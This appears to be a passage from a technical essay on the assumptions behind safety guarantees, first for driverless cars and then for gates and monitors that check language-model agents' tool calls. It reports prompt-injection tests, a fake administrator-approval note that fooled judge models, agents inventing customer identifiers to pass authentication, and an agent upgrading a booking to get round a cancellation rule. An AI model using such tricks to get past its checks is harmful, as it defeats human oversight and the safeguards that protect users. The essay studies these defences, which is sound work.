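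Developers have to state measurable limits. If their system can handle only light rain, they should give a figure, such as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. One limit may depend on another, for example a top speed of 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain. A general term includes everything under it, so a description that permits rain without a limit also permits heavy rain. A mapped zone likewise includes everything inside it unless the developers explicitly exclude something. Developers who forget an exclusion therefore promise more than they intended, whereas in model checking a forgotten situation means that they have proved less than they think.

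When conditions approach a limit, the car has to slow down, hand over to a person or stop safely. It needs this fallback because, as ISO acknowledges, no practical description covers everything that can happen where the car drives.

An operational design domain may include pedestrians and other cars without limiting what they do. A proof that the car avoids collisions also needs assumptions that limit their behavior.

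### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a model called responsibility-sensitive safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The model is meant to guarantee that a car will never cause an accident, according to a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For example, the car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. The car could still be in an accident, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it. The model's rules apply however the software chooses its actions, so engineers can build a gate from them.

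For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = [v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)]₊

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's highest acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the lowest rate at which the rear car brakes afterwards.
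- b_max is the highest rate at which the front car is assumed to brake.
- [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms add up to the farthest the rear car can travel before it stops. They match the condition in the corrected controller of Selvaraj and colleagues, with ρ in place of T. The last term subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop, which that condition did not include because the obstacle was stationary.

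If the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front. When the gap first becomes too small, there is still just enough room for both cars to stop. If the cars reach the same speed while both are braking, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the gap becomes safe and later falls below d again, the same argument applies.

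The proof assumes that no car drives backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study that formally verifies the model, treats cars driving towards each other as a separate case. It assumes that a car stops completely before changing gear to reverse direction.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. It assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

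10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 metres instead of 25, which leaves the rear car 49.35 metres to stop in. The rear car may need 54.35 metres, so in the worst case it hits the front car at about 25 km/h. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the front car's braking is false. A collision is not certain, because the formula combines several worst cases. The rear car would avoid a collision here by braking at 5.7 m/s² instead of 5.

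A car that hits a fallen tree stops far more suddenly than its brakes would allow. The table shows the worst outcome for three different assumptions about the front car:

| Assumed limit on front car's braking | Minimum distance | Impact speed if it brakes at 10 m/s² | Impact speed if it stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 29.35 m | 25 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 34.35 m | no impact | 51 km/h |
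| no limit | 54.35 m | no impact | no impact |

Dropping the limit makes the proof cover even the fallen tree, but the cars must then keep much further apart. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about a third fewer cars than with a limit of 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car cannot treat every vehicle in front as stationary without disrupting normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

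### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

In April 2022, the international engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. In slides on the final draft, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For some common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities developers have to bound. If the car follows another road user, they need a limit on how hard that road user brakes. If a pedestrian is crossing, they need limits on the pedestrian's speed, changes of direction and response time.

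The draft uses symbols for these limits, such as β_max for the hardest braking, and gives no numbers. Another IEEE document, from 2024, gives guidance on choosing values. At the time of the slides, German regulations already allowed a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

Choosing a value is harder for pedestrians. Among the studies that IEEE lists, one gives an average speed of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk, while the highest speed for someone running across an intersection is 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters. A pedestrian 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at the lower speed and in 0.24 seconds at the higher one, before a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds had started to brake. A gate set for the higher speed would rarely let the car pass a pedestrian on the pavement, but one set for the lower speed could fail when someone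 runs for a bus.

Developers have to assume something about the environment, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears within the car's stopping distance, as in the example of Selvaraj and colleagues. Driving more slowly shortens that distance, but any moving car needs some room to stop.

Whether an event has a measurable rate also depends on how much a fleet drives. A driver may never experience something that happens once in a million miles, but a fleet that covers 100 million miles will encounter it about 100 times. Developers might therefore reasonably exclude an event from a small trial but have to include it once the fleet drives more.

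The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car may assume a sensible maximum speed for pedestrians and still hit one its cameras failed to detect.

### Objects and variables missing from the list

The control software of the Maeslant barrier exchanges a fixed list of signals with its surroundings, but a driverless car has to estimate from noisy sensor data which objects are nearby. Nobody knows in advance how many there will be or of what kinds. Engineers may also not know which properties of these objects matter, and sensors cannot measure all the properties that engineers do know matter. For example, the formula for following distance has variables for the front car's speed and braking, but none for a ladder coming loose from its roof.

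At the Princess Marijke locks, engineers could let everything outside the controller behave arbitrarily and still prove their requirements. For a car in traffic, a model checker would almost always find an accident if other road users could behave arbitrarily.

Engineers can use probabilities where they have reliable data and let the remaining variables take any value within set limits. They can also start from the car's software and compute the assumptions it needs, as Giannakopoulou and colleagues did for software components. These methods make assumptions more realistic or easier to find, but they work only with the variables in the model. For example, data from driving simulators can improve a model of human drivers but will not show how drivers react to something the simulator leaves out.

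### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and that videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests remote confirmation before it proceeds. With so many signals out, these requests formed a backlog, and Waymo acknowledges that the delays in answering them added to the congestion.

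A small overload is enough to cause long waits. To take invented numbers, suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem, because the backlog forms only when many cars request help at once.

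The cars' design relied on remote staff answering quickly. They could when few cars needed help at once, but the power cut made many cars request help together, as in a common-cause failure at a nuclear plant. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. As with Ariane 5, a design stayed in use after the conditions it suited had changed. ISO's classification of driving conditions includes data connections, but a car with a perfect connection can still wait for a person to become available.

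The fallback also had a side effect, because many cars that stop and wait at once can block a street that ambulances need. A single stopped car does little harm, and the rule on following distance permits it to stand still indefinitely. Waymo's account mentions no collisions, so a guarantee that the cars never cause one might have held throughout.

Waymo paused its service during the power cut and instructed the cars to pull over. It then began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. Cars that request help less often depend less on remote staff but more on their own software's decisions at each junction. An operator could also reduce the risk by keeping extra staff available or limiting the number of cars on the road when staff are busy.

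### What a driving record can show

One incident is weak evidence about how safe the cars are overall. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles driven without a human driver and "a record of improving road safety", but its account of the power cut gives no crash rates.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. At this rate, a fleet would average about 3.3 fatal accidents in 100 million miles, with about a 4% chance of none. Driving that far without a fatal accident would therefore be fairly good evidence that a fleet is safer than this benchmark. But they think society will demand a rate a thousand times lower, and a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim that it meets that rate.

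They also argue that any change to the planning software means counting miles from zero again. This seems too strict, since a small update leaves most of a car's behaviour unchanged. Still, miles driven before Waymo's update are weak evidence about how its cars now handle dark junctions.

Minor crashes and near misses happen more often than fatal accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. A European Commission study, as summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website of vehicle regulation documents, tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This supports using following distance as a measure of risk. However, the data came from human drivers, and a learned system may crash for other reasons.

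Even a precise crash rate would not show whether the assumptions hold, because it averages over all the miles a fleet drives, and large power cuts affect very few of those miles. It would also not count a blocked street where nobody crashed.

### The rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and must monitor its performance on the road. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts relied less on tests with fixed pass marks than on safety management, monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). This gives manufacturers considerable freedom to choose their assumptions, as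 long as they can defend them.

One part of these rules, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed amendments from October 2026 that bear on the problem in San Francisco. The European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain suggested possible requirements for how a car should behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

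Japan raised the question of systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model doesn't have to explicitly estimate the distance to the car in front, so a gate based on following distance might need its own sensors and software to measure it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

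The United States has no national performance standard for driverless cars. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the government is preparing one with an industry partner to replace a patchwork of state rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has made exemptions from existing standards easier to obtain for unusual vehicles. It also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until July 2027 on topics including remote assistance and interactions with emergency services.

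## What do guarantees for language-model agents assume?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email, receives the result and picks the next call. If these calls are its only way to affect anything, a gate can check each one before it runs. Engineers who build such a gate have to assume limits on what each tool can do, just as those who build one for a car have to assume a limit on how fast a pedestrian can run.

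### From transcripts to a table of outcomes

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) computes such a gate from ordinary records of past work. This is one way to obtain the list of safe actions that the general theorem of Wan and colleagues took as given.

A transcript contains every prompt, call and reply up to that point, so nobody can list all possible transcripts. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few true-or-false facts that an engineer chooses. In their file-system example, the facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for a change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. These four facts give 16 possible states. The calls also fall into a few types, such as read, write and delete. One type, halt, ends the task and hands control to a person.

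For each pair of a state and a call, the engineer lists the states that may follow. The logs show how often each one did follow, but the true probabilities may differ from these frequencies. Baheri and Wei therefore consider all probabilities within a distance

β = √[(2/n) · ln((2^k − 2) · R/δ)]

of the frequencies, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences. The symbols have these meanings:

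- n is the number of observations of this pair that the calculation uses.
- k is the number of listed outcomes.
- R is the number of pairs in the table.
- δ is the accepted probability that the logs are misleading about any pair.

Suppose R is 50, δ is 0.05, and a call's list contains one harmless and one harmful outcome. If the harmful outcome never occurred in 10,000 observations, the calculated upper bound on its probability is β/2, or about 2%. With 100 observations, the bound is about 20%. If the logs contain fewer observations than the minimum the engineer set in advance, the bound is 1.

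The worst-case calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls, starting from state s. V_0 is 1 in harmful states and 0 in all others. For the other states,

V_k(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′).

The first maximum is taken over the calls a that the gate permits, so it covers every possible agent. The second is taken over the probabilities q that are consistent with the logs. For their shield, Pranger and Könighofer assumed that the agent would make the safest choices later. Baheri and Wei assume the most harmful choices that the gate permits, so their result bounds the risk of a whole task instead of a single decision.

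A program builds the gate by first permitting everything, then forbidding one call in one state at a time until the worst-case risk falls below a chosen budget. It tries to forbid calls that the task rarely needs. It can always meet the budget, because a gate that permits only halting has zero risk.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Once the facts and the next call are known, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of what follows, and these probabilities stay the same over time.
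- Harm is permanent.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is always safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it.
- The engineer has listed every state that can follow each call.

If the assumptions hold, the bound applies with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) to every agent behind the gate, as in Wan and colleagues' theorem.

### Tests on a grid and in a file system

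Baheri and Wei first used a 7-by-7 grid whose true probabilities they knew. The agent had to travel between opposite corners without entering a central block of nine cells, and each move slipped with probability 0.16. From 12,000 logged runs, the program built a gate with a certified risk of 0.072 over 16 moves. The true risk with the worst possible agent was 0.009. In 100 repetitions with fresh logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

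The gap between the two numbers comes from limited data. With 120,000 runs, the certified risk of the same gate fell to 0.023. Limited data also makes the gate stricter. It forbade 50.5% of the available moves, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the calculation could have used every logged observation. The calculation uses a fixed number of observations per pair because the logging agent's earlier results influence which pairs it visits again, which would bias a count chosen afterwards.

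The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation and then change production files. The agent could cause harm by giving itself write access to production without confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then using the send tool. The 4,000 logged episodes came from a competent scripted agent that did neither, so they contained no harm.

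A gate that took the logged frequencies as exact gave these unseen events a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm with all 200 random seeds. Baheri and Wei's gate treats a call with no observations as if it could lead to any outcome on its list. It blocked 4.2% of the pairs, and the adversarial agent caused no harm. A cruder gate, which blocked any pair with fewer than ten observations, was just as safe but blocked 80.2%.

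Baheri and Wei then put seven agents behind one gate for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the others were three sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5, each with two settings for randomness. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the gate, the worst agent was unsafe in 84.7% of episodes. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The table shows the agents without added randomness:

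| Agent | Unsafe without gate | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scripted | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle-sized model tended to skip the confirmation. When the gate refused its call, the model got the confirmation and could then finish the task. The smallest model repeated the forbidden call until the gate halted the episode.

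These are weak models by current standards, but the adversarial agent is a harder test than any of them, and the proof also covers stronger models. A more serious limitation is that Baheri and Wei wrote the file system themselves to fit their assumptions. Their results show that the calculation works, but a real company's files and tools may not meet those assumptions.

They tested the first assumption by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous one, and found no dependence in any of the 15 pairs with enough data. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 pairs failed, so the test can detect a missing fact. Only 2 of the 7 failed when they also took the previous call into account, because the same data had to cover more cases. The test examines only pairs that occur in the logs and only one kind of dependence, so a pass doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

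Baheri and Wei also prove a limit on how much a small error in this assumption can raise the bound. If the rest of the transcript can shift the probabilities by a distance of at most η, the bound for T calls rises by at most Tη/2. Keeping this increase to at most 0.01 over ten calls would require η ≤ 0.002, so no probability could shift by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting such small shifts would take roughly a million observations of each pair. In the file-system logs, the least-visited pair that met its quota had 9,118 observations.

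### Rules that a gate can check exactly

An organisation usually starts from written rules instead of a table of states. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a gate can enforce, using the example of an assistant that handles a person's email and payments. It must follow three rules:

- Never email personal data to someone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
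- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

Ray requires the gate to stop every violation and never to block or alter a call in a run that obeys the rule. The gate has to decide before each call, because nobody can take back an email or a payment. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise a violation from the calls so far and the facts available to it.

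The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it permits the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but only where payments can be delayed.

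The spending cap is easy to enforce. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and permits a transfer only if the new total stays within the cap. If the cap is €100 and the agent has already sent €70, the gate permits a further €30 but refuses €40. This check is exact whatever the agent is trying to do, provided that the gate has a trustworthy clock. Without one, an agent that could change the date could get a new allowance. To enforce the rule about revoked access, the gate needs only a record of whether the user has revoked it.

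Some rule languages are so expressive that no program can check every set of rules written in them. Ray proves that if a language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether the set forbids anything. A program can always determine this for caps and quotas whose totals only rise.

### Rules that need a judgement

A classifier or language model has to judge whether an email contains personal data, because a counter cannot detect this. Either may miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Engineers can choose a threshold for its score by testing it on known violations, but this works only if future violations resemble the test examples.

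Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were goals of attacks on an agent. With a target of at most 5% missed attacks, the method always set a threshold that blocked everything. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

The result at 5% reflects the small sample as well as the judges. The method has to allow for one more missed violation, so with n examples it cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Each half of Ray's data contained 17 or 18 attacks, so the lowest rate it could certify was 5.3%, and even a perfect judge would have failed at 5%.

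With Ray's basic method, longer tasks require far more known violations for calibration. Limiting the risk to 5% over 20 emails means limiting the miss rate to 0.25% per decision, which requires at least 399 known violations. Ray shows that engineers can avoid this increase by calibrating on whole tasks, but they then need recorded tasks that resemble future ones from beginning to end.

An attacker can also make violations look different from the test examples. Ray added a short note to the attack instructions, claiming that an administrator had approved them. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A spending total does not have this weakness, because a persuasive note does not change the amount spent.

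Refusals can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. A 3-billion-parameter judge as the gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 5 attacks succeeded only with the smaller judge and 22 only with the larger one.

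Ray concludes that logs recorded without a gate are not enough to predict how a system will behave with one. After a refusal, one agent may finish safely while another proposes a new violation, even if both behaved identically before. Baheri and Wei's calculation avoids this problem because it covers every possible response to a refusal, but it assumes that the facts supplied to the gate are true. If a fallible judge decides whether a draft contains personal data, the gate may look up the wrong state and permit a call that the table forbids in the true state. The certificate does not include the probability of this error.

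### Turning written rules into logic

Someone also has to translate the rules into a form that a program can check. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system in which a language model drafts formal rules from a company's policy and its tool descriptions, and people then check and correct them. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it:

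∀ cancellation c, ∃ check c′ such that c′ ≺ c, c′ and c concern the same reservation, and c′ returned "true".

The sign ≺ means "happened before".

Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. The verifier Dafny checks that each call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path follows the rules. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the rules. The agent may depart from the plan, but it can return to it for guidance if the monitor rejects a call.

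He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks and recorded no rule violations. Other safeguards kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations. With Soteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative. In five repeated runs with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, however, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a simpler monitor 48.0%, a difference too small to show which is better.

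The absence of violations is less impressive because He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some of these rules and added others while auditing the results. Still, the monitor was essential. With verified plans alone, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed all the rules in only 80% of airline tasks, because it could deviate from the plan.

An agent could follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. In one case, an agent running without any safeguard upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their two cancellation rules allow an agent to cancel after any earlier lookup that shows business class and a check that the customer has not flown. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, make the check and cancel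 without breaking either rule.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider translation into logic the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote formal descriptions of planning problems with correct syntax in 96.1% of cases, but with the correct meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. For temporal logic, which describes the order of events, another study found that 44% to 86% of translations were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

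GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. But a company that writes a new rule has no correct formula to compare the translation with, so a person still has to read the translation. Without that check, the formula may be weaker than the rule, as with the Maeslant barrier's spring setting.

He and colleagues produced 98 rules for their three benchmarks, spending a few hours on each benchmark. Some rules are very simple, for example that an email's subject must not be empty or that the recipient's address must contain @. A program can check such rules exactly, but they protect much less than Ray's rule about personal data.

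### Does a gate stop the agent from finishing its work?

Dantas and colleagues also warn that blocking unsafe actions may not lead to safely completed tasks. Their main evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open models on airline and retail tasks. A verifier intervened in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Agents often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. After an intervention, they completed the task at most 21% of the time.

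This is weak evidence about verified gates. The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, with different instructions, and after three rejected attempts the system carried out the last proposal anyway. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, as they do for six of the field's other eight main claims.

Other results show that a gate does not always reduce success. Baheri and Wei's gate left their largest model's success unchanged and raised a smaller one's, and Soteria raised success on the airline and retail tasks. On a third benchmark, with files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a safeguard, but only 11.6% of all tasks were completed without violations. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%. How much a gate reduces success seems to depend largely on whether the agent has a permitted way to continue after a refusal.

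### When tools, data and other agents change

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives certificates that hold only for one mix of tasks, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents, and it states that upgrading a model invalidates them. Baheri and Wei's bound still holds after such an upgrade, which is an advantage when companies replace their models every few months. However, it does not hold after every change in the environment, and some of its five assumptions are more easily violated than others.

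The assumption that harm is permanent is the safest, because engineers can make it true by defining harm as something that has happened, such as a file having been deleted. If someone later restores the file from a backup, the calculation still counts the deletion as harm, which only makes the bound more cautious. Engineers must repeat the calculation if the organisation changes what it counts as harm.

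Halting is safe for an agent that only reads files, but it can cause harm when the agent is partway through a change. An agent that halts while updating a server may leave it offline, and one that halts during a transfer may have taken money out of one account without paying it into another. Waymo's taxis caused a similar problem when they stopped and blocked streets. Other programs may also continue from the agent's half-finished work. Engineers can assume that halting is safe for tasks in which every intermediate state is acceptable. For other tasks, they can combine several calls into one that either finishes or has no effect.

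The assumption that the environment does not react to the agent's identity is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whichever agent asks. Hidden instructions in a file do not violate this assumption, since they affect which calls the agent chooses, and the bound covers every choice. The assumption is less reasonable for people. In Baheri and Wei's simulation, each read obtains confirmation with probability 0.5 for every agent, but a person may approve a request more readily if a new model words it more persuasively. The engineer would then have to include the relevant features of the wording in the call type, which again requires a fallible judge.

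The assumption that the facts capture everything relevant is likely to fail when several agents share an environment. Suppose a person confirms one agent's change to a file, and a second agent edits the file before the first writes to it. The fact "has confirmation" is still true, but the person confirmed a change to a different version. A gate can more reliably track facts about its own agent's calls, such as the spending total, because it records those calls itself. But two assistants with separate gates and a cap of €100 each can send €200 to the same recipient, unless the gates share one total. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns more generally that agents that seem safe when tested separately may produce an unsafe result together.

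This assumption also requires the probabilities to stay constant, although websites, databases and users change. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which calibrates a risk threshold on past runs, handles such drift by adding a term to its bound:

L · W(past runs, current runs).

W measures how far current runs have moved from past runs, and L limits how quickly risk can grow with this distance. The guarantee then becomes approximate. Engineers need data from after the change to estimate W, so a sudden change can cause harm before they notice it.

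The list of possible tool results can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent or the call. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied a tool server that lets agents use the code-hosting site GitHub. If a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 of the server makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. The researchers had a model prepare such a call for version 1.4, then rolled the server back to version 1.3, where the same call requested a public repository.

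An engineer who studied only version 1.4 would list one possible result for this call. Baheri and Wei's calculation treats a call with a single listed result as certain, so it sets β to zero no matter how few logs there are. After the rollback, the gate would permit the call and the certificate would still show the old risk.

Such differences do not always appear in the tools' descriptions. Kim and Kang found two versions of a database tool with the same relevant description. In read-only mode, the older version still changed the database, while the newer one refused the same call. In both versions of the GitHub tool, a call that explicitly asked for a private repository had the same effect. A gate could therefore require this setting, but only if someone knew that it mattered.

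Engineers can list more outcomes as a precaution, which never invalidates the proof but weakens the bound. In the earlier example, a harmful outcome that never occurred in 10,000 observations could still have a 2% probability per call, which gives a worst-case risk of about 18% over ten calls. Reducing that risk below 5% would take about 150,000 observations of each pair. The problem is worse for a tool that runs arbitrary programs, because almost any state could follow a call. The gate would have to block the tool unless engineers split it into narrower calls.

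Longer lists also help only with states that the facts can describe. If no fact records whether a repository is public, an engineer cannot list its exposure as an outcome, and the calculation cannot include it as harm.

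## Can assumptions be monitored or enforced while the agent works?

When a tool server reverts to an older version, as the GitHub server did in Kim and Kang's experiment, an environment assumption can become false without any error message. A company could prevent this by installing one version and blocking changes to it. It could also have a program check the version number before each call and stop the agent if it has changed. Both measures work because the company can control the version or at least see it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal analysis of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, states that, in general, a safeguard can stop only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes.

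### Enforced, observable and unchecked assumptions

Engineers can enforce some assumptions by how they build the system. An agent without write permission for a database cannot change it, a gate that adds up payments can keep them below a cap, and a computer without a network connection cannot send anything over the internet. A fence can keep people away from a robot. Someone still has to set the permissions correctly and maintain the fence, but engineers can inspect both before the agent starts work.

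An assumption is observable if a program can check it during operation, early enough to act on the result. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, gives the examples of response times, available permissions, sensor errors and limits on disturbances. Known faults are also observable if the equipment reports them.

Engineers can neither enforce nor observe the remaining assumptions. They cannot write a check for a hazard that nobody has thought of, and no sensor measures what a person intends to do. In these cases, Gopinath recommends finding evidence outside the system, using more cautious assumptions, or making a weaker claim.

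Rijkswaterstaat could monitor or enforce several assumptions of the BesW proof. BesW could reject any order from BOS that does not fit the sequences in the model. It could also warn the operators when the reported pump and valve failures form a combination that the proof does not cover. This check would miss a partial failure, such as the weak pump in Ponsioen's example, unless someone also measured the flow.

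Enforcement covers only the limit engineers wrote down. In one of Gopinath's examples, two agents share a budget of 10, but their supervisor approves only totals up to 5. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor approves this and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The enforcement gate permits this because the total of 8 is within the budget, although the supervisor would have refused it. Anyone who relies on the last approved total will also think the agents have spent only 2.

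### How a proof leads to a monitor

An assumption monitor is a program that checks whether an environment assumption still holds while the system runs. Systems that keep changing have a greater need for such checks. Rushby noted in *Runtime Certification* (2008) that certifiers traditionally examine software in its final form, but developers often don't settle the final configuration until installation or later.

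Before engineers can monitor an assumption, they have to notice that the proof depends on it. Rushby's later paper *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* uses failed proofs to find such assumptions. Its example is a pair of aircraft computers that receive the same sensor data and calculate the same command. A checker compares the two commands and reports a fault if they differ. Rushby wants to prove that, as long as the checker reports no fault, the command is the one a faultless computer would have sent.

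The model checker first found a run in which both computers failed and produced the same wrong command. Rushby excluded this case with an assumption and added the device that distributes the sensor data to the model. Two more counterexamples followed, and the proof finally succeeded under three assumptions:

- If both computers are faulty, their commands differ.
- If the computers receive different data, their commands differ.
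- If the computers receive the same data, the data is correct.

If any one of these assumptions is removed, the model checker finds a counterexample. Rushby suggests deriving monitors directly from such assumptions, but this is only partly possible here. The system's checker can compare the data that the two computers received and detect when they differ. It cannot tell whether the data are correct, because it has no access to the correct values. The model also includes a signal that shows when a computer is faulty, which real hardware does not provide. Engineers have to support these two assumptions in other ways, such as using separate power supplies and analyzing how the distribution device can fail. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they have verified.

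Deriving a monitor is easier when the assumption concerns something measurable. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, describes a robot that drives along a three-lane path while obstacles come towards it. The robot must be stationary whenever an obstacle in its lane is within 1 unit of distance. A model checker proves this under the assumption

v_max ≤ 2,

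where v_max is the highest speed, in units per step, that any obstacle can reach. The robot's sensors cannot measure how fast an obstacle could go, so the monitor uses the highest speed they have measured so far:

v_observed ≤ 2.

The same method works for other quantities. The engineer compares the assumed value with a measured value instead of the true one.

The assumption monitor reports obstacles that move too fast even when they don't endanger the robot, whereas a monitor that checks only the safety property would give no warning. Under Aniculăesei's formula, the alarm would never end, because the formula keeps the highest speed seen so far. In the worked example, however, the alarm ends once the fast obstacles have passed, and the robot again relies on a speed limit that obstacles have just broken.

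Some assumptions concern how often something happens. In a later version of the example, an obstacle may jump across two lanes in one step with a probability of at most 1%, and the monitor compares this limit with the observed frequency. Such a monitor takes time to become reliable. If the true probability were 5%, there would be a 36% chance of no jump in the first 20 steps. If it were 1%, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one jump in those steps, which would raise the observed frequency to 5% or more and cause a false alarm.

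### When an alarm helps

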